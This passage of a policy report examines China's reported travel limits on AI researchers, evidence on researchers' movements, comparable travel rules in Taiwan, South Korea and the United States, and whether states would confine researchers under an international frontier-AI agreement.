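The Manus case is much weaker evidence about how China treats ordinary research staff. Officials had a specific transaction to investigate and reportedly restricted two executives who had arranged it. The reports do not name any engineers or mention a ban on Zhang Tao. Many other Chinese-founded companies have moved to Singapore, but there are no comparable named cases among their founders, perhaps because few have sold an AI company to a large American company.

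Officials have no similar reason to act against an engineer at Alibaba or DeepSeek who has sold nothing and faces no inquiry, and Bloomberg's sources did not necessarily link the wider travel curbs to Manus. A case in which border officers stopped a named researcher who was not under investigation would be much better evidence of how research staff are routinely treated, but no such case has become public.

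## What data on researchers' movements show

If China's controls keep many AI researchers at home, data on where they work and which conferences they attend should eventually show it. These data do not depend on anonymous sources. But most published studies follow careers only up to 2025, before the approval rule, and they record where people work but not whether they were free to leave.

Much of the evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference held each December. It rejects most submissions, so analysts treat its authors as a sample of the field's elite.

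### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

In October 2026 The New York Times reported a ratio that other outlets soon repeated. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint, says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) refers to one researcher who "made the reverse move". Both wordings sound like a count of people who moved during the year.

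The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang in September 2026, examines where NeurIPS authors work. It defines a researcher's origin by the country of their first degree. For every author with an American first degree who worked in China, the study found 30 with a Chinese first degree who worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio doesn't show when people moved, so a professor who left Shanghai in 1995 counts the same as an engineer who left last year.

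Most returnees can't be identified under this definition. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in California before returning to China counts as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China, just like a colleague who never left. A Chinese citizen who returned after a first degree in Boston counts as an American-origin researcher working in China.

The ratio also reflects how many researchers each country trains. In the 2025 sample, 57% of authors had a Chinese first degree and 13% an American one, so the ratio would have been about 4.4 to 1 if both groups had been equally likely to work in the other country. The actual ratio implies that Chinese-origin authors were about seven times as likely to work in the United States as American-origin authors were to work in China. This difference is strong evidence of American employers' appeal but almost no evidence about Chinese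 travel rules.

### More Chinese graduates work in China

The share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China is a more useful figure. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 authors, about 40% of everyone with a paper at the 2025 conference, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives a figure for 2019 from a sample of 675 authors. The 2019 figure includes people who were still studying, so the comparison is rough.

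| NeurIPS conference | Chinese-origin authors who were in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 57% | Carnegie Endowment |
| 2025 | 69% | Carnegie Endowment |

Most of the rise came before the press reported any travel limits on private-sector researchers. Authors submitted papers for the 2025 conference in May of that year, about two months after the DeepSeek story and a year before the reports of the approval rule. The 2025 figure therefore cannot show any effect of that rule.

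The rise is also too large for the early controls to explain. The sample contained roughly 5,900 Chinese-origin authors, so an increase of 12 percentage points since 2022 represents about 700 people. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees, many of whom would have stayed in China anyway.

Ma and Yang suggest two other causes: Chinese graduates can find jobs more easily in their own booming industry, and the United States has tightened its visa rules for them. Ma called China's AI industry "formidable", according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). A Stanford report found that the flow of technology experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle overall, according to Rogelberg's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026). This supports the idea that American conditions matter, because Chinese travel limits could not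 have deterred people from other countries.

China still loses more elite researchers than it gains. Ma and Yang calculated a net loss of 1,729 for China in the 2025 sample and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. Elite researchers who trained in China were less likely to work outside the country than in 2022, but their number grew so quickly that they made up a larger share of elite researchers in the United States.

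### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek publishes the names of the people who contribute to its models, which makes its staff unusually easy to study. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek*, Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public database of research, to look up the affiliations and citations of the researchers named on the company's first five major papers. They updated the study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, in June 2026. The table combines the update with figures from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, and an earlier Hoover Institution summary.

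| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, never affiliated outside China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Authors with any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Authors who contributed to every paper | 31 | 31 |

The 271 authors in 2026 included 126 who had studied or worked abroad. Johnston and Zegart found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that 63% of the authors with American ties in the first study had spent just one year in the United States.

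The last row of the table comes closest to testing whether DeepSeek has kept its most important staff. Thirty-one people contributed to all of the first five papers, and 31 contributed to all seven. Everyone in the second group is also in the first, so they should be the same people. All of them were still on the author list in April 2026, when DeepSeek published its V4 paper, 13 months after the passport story. A paper can credit someone who has since resigned, but there is no sign in the record that the core team left in protest at the restrictions.

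Author lists cannot show why researchers stayed. In OpenAlex, the record of a researcher who loves the job looks the same as that of one whose employer is holding their passport.

The update also found that 70% of the internationally mobile authors had ended up in China. This is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because the study includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers and leaves out those who settled abroad and never contributed to the Chinese company's work.

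### Chinese researchers already in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang identified 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in the 2019 NeurIPS sample and checked where they were working in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

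Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term. The study's result of 87 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 92%, so it does not show a clear change. It also provides little evidence about Chinese travel limits, because less than one of its six years came after the first reports of them.

The ten who returned were influential. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. A policy that discouraged just a few such people from returning could deprive China of a leading company without changing any percentage in these studies.

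More recent accounts suggest that returns are increasing. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) described a growing number of AI researchers going back to China in June 2026, after Bloomberg had reported the approval rule. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reported a similar trend among academics that September. The trend is much older than China's reported controls on private AI staff. Across the sciences, departures from the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to China rose from 48% to 67%, according to figures compiled by ICAS, a Washington think tank.

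### Who attends conferences abroad

Travel limits should affect conference trips sooner than careers, but nobody appears to have published how many authors from DeepSeek, Alibaba or similar companies attended major foreign conferences in 2025 and 2026, gave talks remotely or withdrew. There also appears to be no public report of a named DeepSeek researcher leaving for a foreign employer after the passport story. Fifteen of the 201 authors in the first Hoover study worked for American employers, but a count of current affiliations does not show when they moved.

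Chinese companies still attended American conferences after the 2025 travel warning. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS that December, and ByteDance was also recruiting, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. They hoped to hire Chinese graduates of American universities. Taobao belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies whose staff reportedly needed approval a few months later. However, recruiters are not frontier researchers, and a company could have staffed its booth with employees who already lived in America.

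Paper counts are even less informative. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, a machine-written news summary, reports that mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for over half of the accepted papers at ICLR, another major AI conference, in 2026. But a paper can have twenty authors, and one of them can present it while the rest stay in China.

### Other reasons for staying away

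Even a clear fall in attendance could have several causes. Before the first stories about travel limits appeared, Jiang's *NeurIPS, the ‘AI Olympics’, gets new hurdles in Canada* reported that some Chinese researchers could not get visas for the conference when it met there. Others may fear the American border. Chinese engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched electronic devices. Flights between China and the United States were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025.

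Politics complicated NeurIPS 2026 in particular. In March its organisers announced that they would bar papers from institutions under American sanctions. Two Tencent researchers then declined senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). AcademicJobs' *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash* reports that China's national science association stopped paying for scholars to attend. The organisers apologised and changed the policy's wording, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology*. Some Chinese researchers may still have stayed away. A member of the organising committee wrote on Chinese social media that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others", according to The Wire China's *The AI Science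 Separation* (2026).

Company secrecy can also look like a travel limit. A Chinese or American company may keep its best engineers away from conferences because they might talk too freely or competitors might recruit them.

Career data also lag behind actual moves. If an engineer left Alibaba for a foreign company in June 2026, a few weeks after the approval story, they might submit their next paper in early 2027 and publish it that summer. A database would record the new employer only after that. If the 2026 rules caused a wave of resignations, most of them would not yet appear in the data.

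### A comparison that could isolate the limits

Researchers could separate many of these causes by comparing people and destinations that they affect differently. China's approval rule reportedly applies to important people, wherever they travel. American visa refusals affect both junior and senior staff, but only for trips to the United States. Singapore is a good comparison because Chinese citizens can visit it without a visa, and it hosted ICLR in April 2025.

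A study could take conference papers from the companies named in the reports, use programmes and recordings to check which authors attended in person, and compare attendance before and after the rule. The results in the table are invented and are given in percentage points.

| Change in attendance | Conferences in Singapore | Conferences in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | −25 | −40 |
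| Junior authors | −5 | −20 |

In this example, junior attendance fell by 5 points in Singapore, perhaps because budgets shrank. It fell by 15 points more in the United States, which would suggest visas, fear of the border or politics as the cause. Attendance among senior authors fell by 20 points more than among juniors in both places, as it should under an approval rule for important staff. If this extra fall had appeared only in the United States, the older travel warning would be a better explanation.

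The method has weaknesses. Senior researchers may travel less because they have become busier, so the study would also need to compare them with senior authors from Chinese companies outside the reported controls. Companies might send juniors in place of restricted seniors, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Some juniors may also need approval to travel. Even a simple comparison would need about 100 authors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, which is more senior researchers than DeepSeek alone could supply.

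### Whether limits drive researchers away

Bloomberg warned that ambitious engineers might leave earlier, and they plausibly have an incentive to do so. If officials restrict people once they become important, the safest time to emigrate is before that happens. A student might take a doctorate abroad and stay, and a junior engineer might accept a foreign offer instead of waiting for promotion. Researchers already abroad have a similar reason to hesitate before returning. A researcher in California can usually visit China and leave again, but one who takes a senior job in Beijing may need permission for every later trip, and their children may need it too.

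The usual reply is that most of the affected staff trained in China and have strong reasons to stay. They can work in their own language, near their families, for companies at the forefront of the field. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that China had many opportunities for such work by 2025, but very few five or ten years earlier. The Star's *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) also said that the country's AI boom gave local researchers good reason to stay.

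The reply is weaker for the researchers officials probably care about most. More than half of DeepSeek's authors with known affiliations had never had one outside China, compared with only ten of the 31 who contributed to every paper. The 80 authors with American affiliations were also the most cited group. These researchers often have foreign contacts and know life abroad, so they could leave more easily than the average engineer and may resent the restrictions more.

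The data so far suggest that the 2025 limits have not caused a large flight of talent. The share of Chinese graduates who work in China has risen, DeepSeek's core team has stayed together, and more researchers seem to be returning. If many researchers had left because of the limits, at least some named departures should have surfaced by now. But the data do not show that the limits helped China keep anyone, because retention was already rising quickly before the limits.

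The effect of the 2026 rules is not yet known, especially on returnees. The number of researchers returning to China could keep growing even if the rules deter some of the best candidates. Averages would not show this, so a survey would be more useful than another count of affiliations. It could ask Chinese doctoral students abroad to choose between pairs of job offers that differ in pay, location and freedom to travel. Their choices would show how much more a Beijing company would have to pay to make up for a rule that their families must ask permission to leave China.

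## What the record suggests about states' willingness to confine researchers

Other governments also limit where some technologists may travel. Taiwan requires people on certain state-funded projects to get approval before visiting mainland China. South Korea set out to check the travel records of key engineers, and the United States requires people with security clearances to seek approval for private trips abroad. These rules mostly apply to people who receive public money, have given consent or have access to secrets. China's reported approval rule is unusual because it applies to some private employees who may have none of these links to the state.

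The difference matters because most frontier AI researchers work for private companies. If governments reserved frontier AI for a joint project, they might worry most about people who had lost their jobs at private developers.

### Taiwan: approval for state-funded technologists

Article 9 of Taiwan's Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area requires officials who handle sensitive matters to get approval before visiting mainland China. In 2022 lawmakers extended the requirement to people working on state-funded core technologies. The extended rule took effect in 2023 and covers stopovers as well as visits, Chung and Chin reported in the Taipei Times.

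The rule applies to people whose work on a listed technology receives government funding above a set threshold. DigiTimes reports that the threshold is 50% and gives the Industrial Technology Research Institute and the Taiwan Space Agency as examples. The requirement continues for three years after a person leaves or the funding ends.

In December 2023 the government listed 22 technologies in fields such as defence, space, semiconductors and information security, according to the legal guide *Investing In... 2026* (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026). By February 2026 the list had grown to 42, according to Chambers' legal guide *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026). Each addition can bring more people under the rule without a new law.

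Those affected should know that they are restricted. In Taiwan, the funded organisation identifies who is on a project and asks them to apply. The National Immigration Agency warns people in its *Notice of Prohibiting Entry to the Mainland Area* that the law forbids them to go without approval. A committee of officials from the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau and other agencies decides each case. Article 9 has no appeal procedure of its own, but Taiwan's general administrative law lets people challenge a refused permit, first within the government and then in court.

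An engineer at a private chipmaker needs no approval if their work receives no qualifying funding. The Economic Democracy Union, a campaign group, argued that the proposed coverage was too narrow to stop the theft of trade secrets, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The government's draft at the time set fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about US$71,500 to US$357,500).

Taiwan also restricts travel only to China, the one rival it is guarding against, and leaves its technologists free to emigrate almost anywhere else. A researcher who needs approval to visit Shanghai can take a job in California without asking anyone, whereas the Chinese rule reportedly applies to any destination.

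In a major emergency, Article 9 gives the cabinet a broader power to temporarily ban or restrict travel to mainland China by everyone in Taiwan, if the legislature agrees. If the legislature is in session and does not vote within a month, that counts as agreement. The approval requirement may also keep expanding, since a draft described by the Taipei Times (2025) would extend it to lower-ranking civil servants who do no classified work.

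### South Korea: checking engineers' travel records

In February 2022 South Korea's trade ministry announced it would monitor departures by engineers in 12 sectors, including semiconductors, batteries, robotics and bioengineering. KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (2022) reported that companies and research institutes would have to register their key staff, who could include foreign nationals working in South Korea.

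The legal basis was a new law on strategic industries, the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022). According to KED Global, Article 14 lets the government look up key researchers' departures after a severe technology leak. This is a weaker control than travel approval because researchers can leave without asking, and the government checks the records afterwards.

The roster includes purely private staff, but their employer must first get their consent to share their information. Looking up their departures without consent would break South Korea's privacy law and give an engineer grounds for a legal challenge, though a court would have no refused trip to review. Experts expected the government to amend that law to exempt top engineers.

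Companies disliked the plan even though a ministry official said they had first asked for action against leaks. They treat the names of their best engineers as trade secrets and feared that the database would leak. One senior engineer asked, "Does this not equate to treating engineers as potential criminals?"

An older South Korean law, the *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, works through employers. According to a 2023 translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires organisations with national core technology to manage the turnover of specialised staff and sign confidentiality agreements with them. Nobody may refuse these measures without a justifiable reason. The measures concern employment and disclosure, and do not themselves stop anyone from leaving the country.

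### The United States: clearance holders and passports

Americans with access to classified information must submit an itinerary and get approval before a private trip abroad, according to guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. They must report any change to the itinerary within five business days of returning. The National Law Review notes that the directive also covers government contractors and exempts some trips, such as those to Puerto Rico and Guam.

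*SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, refers to more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 contractor facilities. Many of them work for private companies, but they came under the travel-reporting rule by accepting a clearance. An uncleared engineer at an American AI company can ordinarily fly to Beijing without telling the government.

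A clearance holder who ignores the rule risks losing the clearance, and often the job that depends on it. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have generally declined to review the merits of clearance decisions.

Stopping someone from leaving altogether would be much harder, and the courts have been more active on this question. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court described the right to travel as part of the liberty the Constitution protects, and held that Congress had not authorised the State Department to refuse passports because of communist beliefs or associations. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Court allowed the department to revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents abroad. That decision rested on what the officer was doing, so it would be a weak precedent for keeping an AI researcher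 at home merely because of what they know.

| Rule | Who needs to comply | How they come under it | Court review | Purely private staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's reported travel approval | AI specialists whom officials consider important | Officials notify them individually | No published procedure for refused trips | Yes |
| Taiwan's travel approval, for mainland China only | People in state-funded core technology work, and some officials | Their project receives enough public money | Yes, under general administrative law | No |
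| South Korea's travel record checks | Key engineers in strategic industries | Employers register them with their consent | Possible over misuse of their data | Yes |
| US travel approval for clearance holders | Officials and contractors with clearances | They accept a clearance | Very limited | Only those with clearances |
| US passport refusal | People in limited legal categories | They meet a legal ground, such as a felony warrant | Yes | Yes, but skill alone is not a ground |

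Of these governments, only China reportedly tells private researchers with no clearance or public funding that they need permission to go abroad. The comparison shows that governments commonly worry about technologists' travel, but not that other states would treat their private researchers as China does.

### From China's conduct to an agreement

To confine researchers is to stop them from leaving the country, whether through an exit ban or by refusing travel approval. The argument that states would do this under an agreement on frontier AI runs as follows:

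1. A state can confine its researchers.
2. China does so to protect a national lead.
3. States would therefore do so under an agreement on frontier AI.

China's exit law lets officials ban people, including researchers, from leaving the country on broad security grounds. The reported bans on the Manus founders suggest officials are willing to use such powers against AI executives.

Keeping track of a few thousand researchers would also not be an administrative problem for a large state, since the American clearance system handles travel by more than a million contractor employees. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies worldwide employ about 5,000 technical staff. The papers for three Chinese model families, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, list a total of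 544 contributors, with any overlap counted twice.

A state's ability to confine researchers, however, varies with its legal system. The American government would probably need a new law to keep private researchers in the country, and would have to defend it in court. No government can use border controls to confine people who already live abroad, and almost a third of the Chinese-trained authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked outside China.

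Bloomberg's sources said the controls were meant to keep know-how from reaching the United States, which gives the claim about China's purpose reasonable support. But officials also feared that foreign governments would detain executives, and the Manus bans arose from a disputed sale. It is unclear how often China's approval rule confines anyone.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from China's current conduct to how states would behave under an agreement. A state that guards its lead keeps the benefit for itself. Under an agreement, it would have to limit its own AI industry and enforce those limits for the benefit of others as well. China is also only one country, with an unusually strong tradition of controlling exits, so its conduct is little evidence of what Britain or Japan would do. A useful prediction has to specify whether the state has joined the agreement and what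 it would gain by keeping its researchers at home.

### What the proposals ask of researchers

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal on this subject. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of AI escaping human control. Their draft would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs, monitors AI chips and prohibits certain research. Creating a globally monitored joint project is one possible condition for ending the halt, but the agreement does not begin with such a project.

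Article IX of the draft suggests three ways to check that researchers obey the research restrictions. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have done restricted research or work in neighbouring fields. Governments could monitor whether and where these people are employed. Auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. The list doesn't include exit bans or travel approval, but it is open-ended, so the parties could add them.

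The draft restricts confinement only when it is retaliation against whistleblowers. Article X forbids governments from retaliating and lists "restriction of movement" as an example. It also protects family members and close associates who are at risk because of the disclosure. Governments must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, and provide documents for safe travel.

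This protects people who report a violation or are at risk because someone else did. It does not give researchers who have reported nothing a general right to travel. A government could require every senior researcher to seek approval for foreign trips and argue that the rule is not retaliation because it applied before anyone complained. The drafters could close this gap by guaranteeing travel to interviews and to the coalition's offices.

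A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research. Some would be very intrusive, such as lie detection, monitoring software on work devices and secure workplaces without personal phones. None restricts foreign travel. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression.

Anyone who wants to verify AI agreements through personnel has good reason to leave researchers free to move. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) explains that checks based on personnel work because large groups find it hard to keep a secret. It lists 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Any of these people might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview, but they are less likely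 to do so if they cannot leave a country whose government is committing the violation.

### A state outside the agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a project led by the United States with its allies and leading Western companies, and argues that a project shared with China would be neither feasible nor desirable. China might well be outside such a project, and if it were, it would probably keep developing frontier AI itself.

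China's existing controls would then serve much the same purpose as they reportedly do now. The joint project would be a rival employer with plenty of money and computing power, so Chinese officials would have even more reason to keep leading researchers at home. China's record is fairly direct evidence for this case, and it seems sound to predict that China would keep or tighten its travel approval requirements.

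Confinement would also make the Chinese programme harder for outsiders to understand. Researchers who cannot travel cannot take part in the joint project, meet its inspectors abroad or reach a country that offers asylum. Confinement would have these effects even if officials wanted only to prevent leaks.

Scher and colleagues list visa bans among the measures for the agreement's members to try before stronger action against a state that is developing superintelligence. A broad ban would unintentionally help such a state keep its researchers, so members would need to exempt scientists who want to leave or give evidence.

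**Interviews with Iraqi scientists.** The UN has tried to overcome this kind of obstacle before. In November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave weapons inspectors private access to anyone in Iraq they wished to interview. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and UNMOVIC, a UN commission that looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. They could hold interviews abroad without Iraqi observers and help interviewees and their families travel.

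The inspectors found this right hard to use. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reports that UNMOVIC had requested private interviews with 13 people and held none. Two of the 13 had just insisted on having a witness present. An UNMOVIC report carried by Scoop put the number of requests at 28, all unsuccessful, and said the commission was still working out how to conduct interviews abroad.

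Some Iraqis eventually spoke to inspectors alone. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes a four-hour session with a senior scientist and shorter ones with a missile expert and a chemical engineer. The inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, apparently without interviewing anyone outside Iraq.

The Iraqi case suggests that a right to interview scientists abroad is of little use if the scientists are afraid to agree. Refusals are also hard to interpret. Investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion, though the refusals could easily have looked like signs of hidden weapons. A Chinese researcher's refusal to meet inspectors would likewise be poor evidence of a secret project.

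Iraq accepted the resolution under heavy pressure. Britain's representative said that Iraq had a final opportunity to disarm and faced serious consequences if it did not, according to a United Nations press release. The Security Council could not impose similar terms on China, which has a veto. Inspectors would probably get access to Chinese researchers only if China agreed, perhaps in exchange for access to American researchers.

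### A state inside the agreement

A member of an international agreement would have a different reason to confine researchers, which is to stop them from taking their skills to a non-member. China's present controls are only indirect evidence of how it would act as a member. They show that officials see emigration as a way for know-how to leave the country and already have the means to limit it, but not that officials would use those means to protect an agreement.

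Member states would have some incentives to confine researchers. If a few experienced people helped a non-member build frontier AI, every member would lose some of the security it had hoped to gain from the agreement. Staff of the joint project would also know its secrets. A government that already ran an approval system could keep it going at little extra cost and present it as a contribution to the common effort.

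A state would also have incentives not to confine its researchers. All the members would benefit from keeping a researcher at home, but the home government would bear the legal and political consequences, so it might prefer to leave enforcement to others. The MIRI draft would not clearly oblige it to act either, since it requires each state to prevent prohibited research within its own jurisdiction, which an emigrant has left.

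Confinement could also undermine trust between members. If China joined but still kept its best researchers from travelling, American officials could not easily tell whether it was preventing leaks or hiding the staff of a secret project. China would have the same worry about confined American researchers, so both governments would have reason to insist that important researchers remain available for interviews.

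The proposals differ on where those interviews should take place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. The later MIRI draft lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official from the home state could protect the researcher from abusive questions but, as the Iraqi experience suggests, could also intimidate them. An interview abroad with an independent lawyer present would address both concerns, if the home state could not block it by refusing permission to travel.

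Democracies would probably start by restricting the travel of people who accept such limits as a condition of their work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) assumes that staff at the core of a centralised project would need stricter security clearances than a verification team outside it. An American employee of a joint project might therefore need approval for private trips, much as clearance holders do now. Taiwan's rule is a similar model for people whose work depends on public money.

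These models would not cover the people most likely to accept an offer from a non-member. A researcher whose private employer had closed its frontier programme might have no clearance, no public funding and no job. China could keep such a person at home under its existing law, but most democracies would need a new legal power.

The project's location would also matter. Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the case of Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in June 2026, was a reminder of how many kinds of people China could stop from leaving. China said Min Zin was suspected of breaking the law. Foreign scientists might hesitate to work at a site in China without a firm guarantee that they could go home, and Chinese scientists might want the same guarantee for a site in the United States, given the arrest of Huawei's Meng Wanzhou.

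Future Chinese decisions could provide better evidence than the present record, for example if officials regularly let listed researchers work at international scientific bodies or relaxed the controls after an agreement with the United States. If they kept the controls after the two countries had agreed to share AI research, confinement under a wider agreement would look more likely.

### Objections and replies

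The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognise the right to leave any country. The covenant permits legal limits necessary for purposes such as national security, but the UN Human Rights Committee wrote in its General Comment No. 27 (1999) that merely holding state secrets is not enough to justify keeping a person in the country. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing a passport for foreign travel to a former employee of a rocket design company. The court pointed out that he could have passed on secrets without going abroad.

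A government might reply that frontier AI endangers everyone, which is a stronger reason to restrict travel than protecting national secrets. That could justify restricting someone who was about to help a dangerous project, but it is much harder to justify confining thousands of people because of their skills. The objection to confinement would matter most for European members and other states with strong courts. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it.

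Researchers can evade travel limits by advising a foreign team over video call. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Other researchers may emigrate before they are confined.

Useful research can require little hardware. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A few emigrants could therefore make progress with equipment that inspectors would struggle to find. Researchers who never left could do the same, so confinement cannot replace domestic inspections.

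Imperfect confinement can still slow a rival down. Building a frontier system takes far more computing power than testing an idea, and a team that works together every day learns things that are hard to convey in occasional calls. Confinement is more useful if members also control the chip supply, because a non-member then needs both scarce hardware and scarce people.

Automation weakens this reply. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A non-member with a capable model and enough chips would then gain less from hiring a foreign expert. Governments would have less reason to confine people and more reason to guard the models.

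Confinement would anger researchers, whose cooperation an agreement needs. The South Korean engineer quoted by KED Global objected even to a check of travel records. Scher judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Researchers who feel imprisoned by the agreement may be less willing to help enforce it.

Resentment of their government could also make researchers more willing to expose its secret project, and they could report it anonymously without leaving the country. But they will probably take that risk only with a credible promise of safety, which the government can undermine by keeping their families in the country.

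Governments could use pay and jobs to persuade researchers to stay instead of forbidding them to leave. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work since 1994. A 1992 US law also offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology. These programmes addressed the fear that unemployed experts would sell their skills to a dangerous buyer, and an AI agreement would create a very similar fear.

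AI researchers would cost more than Soviet scientists, many of whom had lost most of their income and found modest grants attractive. Leading AI researchers have much better offers. But paying each of the 5,000 technical staff in the MIRI estimate $1 million would cost $5 billion a year, which a group of rich states could afford. Some people would still leave for higher pay, out of loyalty to another country, or because they wanted to keep building frontier systems.

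Incentives would work best for the majority who would accept interesting, well-paid work elsewhere in AI. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the work was illegal, stigmatised and short of investment, though this depends on credible enforcement. If that is roughly right, confining every expert would mostly restrict people who would have obeyed the law anyway. Members could reserve exit bans for people a court found to be preparing to join a prohibited project, and ask everyone else only to report their travel.
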